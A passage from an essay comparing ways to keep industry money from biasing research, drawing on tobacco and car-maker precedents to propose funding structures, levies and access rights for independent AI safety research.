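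Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and in the late 1990s the government was using them to justify stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. The institute chose an outside team to reanalyse the data in confidence, and in 2000 it reported that the original findings largely held up. Car makers had helped pay for the reanalysis, though they had reason to hope for the opposite result.

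Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017, just after launching a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it. It planned to give the foundation almost $1 billion over 12 years. The company had not been a party to the US lawsuits, so the ban on re-creating the industry's old research bodies did not apply to it.

Researchers at the University of Bath and the campaign group Corporate Accountability examined three cases in which the foundation or its grantees tried to publish in journals. They found that foundation staff had confused one journal about the foundation's links to the tobacco industry and tried to gain control of the editorial process. Researchers, including some who worked as editors and reviewers, failed to declare their links to the foundation. Foundation staff and grantees also argued that governments should cooperate with tobacco companies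 to reduce smoking. Corporate Accountability campaigns against the industry, but anyone can check whether a published paper has a declaration.

The two bodies differ most in who funds them. The government paid half of the institute's budget and could have kept paying if the car makers had left in protest, whereas the foundation depended on a single company. The institute also separates the people who choose projects from those who judge the results, and it leaves policy arguments to others. Car makers behaved much worse without these rules. In 2014 a research group funded by German car makers paid a laboratory to expose monkeys to exhaust from a Volkswagen that was later found to contain software for cheating on emissions tests.

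The pooled funds for AI safety fall between the institute and the foundation. Several rival developers and some philanthropists paid for the AI Safety Fund, so no single company controls it. But it has no government money, and the developers might all dislike research that supported slowing down the industry. The UK's Alignment Project is closer to the institute, because a public body runs it and governments supply some of the money. Either fund could adopt the institute's two separate committees, keep company staff off both, and publish every result. It could also collect several years' funding in advance, so that a company couldn't respond to an embarrassing finding by withdrawing its money. An AI version of the institute might also analyse confidential records, such as chatbot logs, that developers won't give to individual academics.

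A stronger version would make the payments compulsory. Anna Gilmore, who directs the tobacco research group at Bath, wants the law to make tobacco companies pay for research administered by independent bodies. California has had something similar since 1988, when voters approved a cigarette tax that pays for research on tobacco-related disease. A small levy on technology companies could raise a lot. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the US government spent $267 million on misinformation research during the four years of the Biden administration. A levy of 0.15% on Meta's research budget would raise about $66 million a year, roughly what the government was spending each year on misinformation research.

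A levy prevents companies from choosing whom to fund, but it may give that power to politicians. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the US government has recently cut or eliminated some of its funding for research on social media and misinformation.

### Refusing the money

Since the 1990s some medical journals have refused papers that tobacco companies paid for, and the *BMJ* adopted this policy in 2013. The policy may exclude sound work. Its best defence is that reviewers can't see the studies a company chose not to publish, and that tobacco companies had spent decades deceiving the public.

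These bans are hard to enforce when the money arrives indirectly. The Bath researchers found that some journals had failed to apply their own policies to work funded by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. According to Times Higher Education's *Force researchers to declare tobacco funding, scholars say* (2021), the Bath researchers wanted academics to list direct and indirect tobacco funding on their academic profiles, and the foundation warned against a boycott. A ban on AI company money would face harder cases, such as a donation from an Anthropic employee who has just sold shares.

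Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty, which took effect in 2005, is a version of sequestration for governments. It obliges them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests, and its guidelines advise against partnerships with tobacco companies. The treaty does not bind universities, and the United States never ratified it. A government that applied the same guidelines to AI could not have accepted Anthropic's and Amazon's money for the Alignment Project.

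In 2019 Utrecht University gave up Philip Morris funding for a study of cigarette smuggling after health organisations objected, and paid for the study with its own money. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam has since announced a moratorium on new funding from groups that aren't aligned with the Paris climate agreement, according to the draft paper *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)*. In Fossil Free Research's *Open Letter*, academics call for a ban on fossil fuel funding at British and American universities, arguing that fossil fuel companies shouldn't pay for research on problems they cause.

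Many faculty members and the American Association of University Professors also opposed bans on tobacco money, according to the draft paper. The University of California's special review is a compromise that lets researchers take the money if colleagues have examined the terms. A university could adopt the same procedure for AI companies, and reviewers could reject a contract that let the company approve the text or see the results before deciding whether to continue.

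Although Utrecht could replace Philip Morris's money, no university could provide access to a company's unreleased model. If METR had refused all dealings with Anthropic, it couldn't have checked the company's August risk report. Bak-Coleman and colleagues similarly reject a complete firewall between companies and academics because collaboration can give researchers data they couldn't otherwise get.

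Refusing only the companies' money would restrict researchers much less. They would have to find other funders, but they could still buy access to released models and test them. METR already refuses payment, although it could still lose its access to unreleased models.

A legal right of access would reduce that threat. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a step towards one because it requires large online platforms to give approved researchers data, although it isn't yet clear how well this works. To protect privacy, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers analyse sensitive data in secure facilities, as they already do with US census data, and that boards without competing interests decide who gets access. The Act doesn't give researchers access to AI models before release. Without such a right, a university that cut all its ties to developers would leave the study of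 unreleased models to people the developers had chosen.
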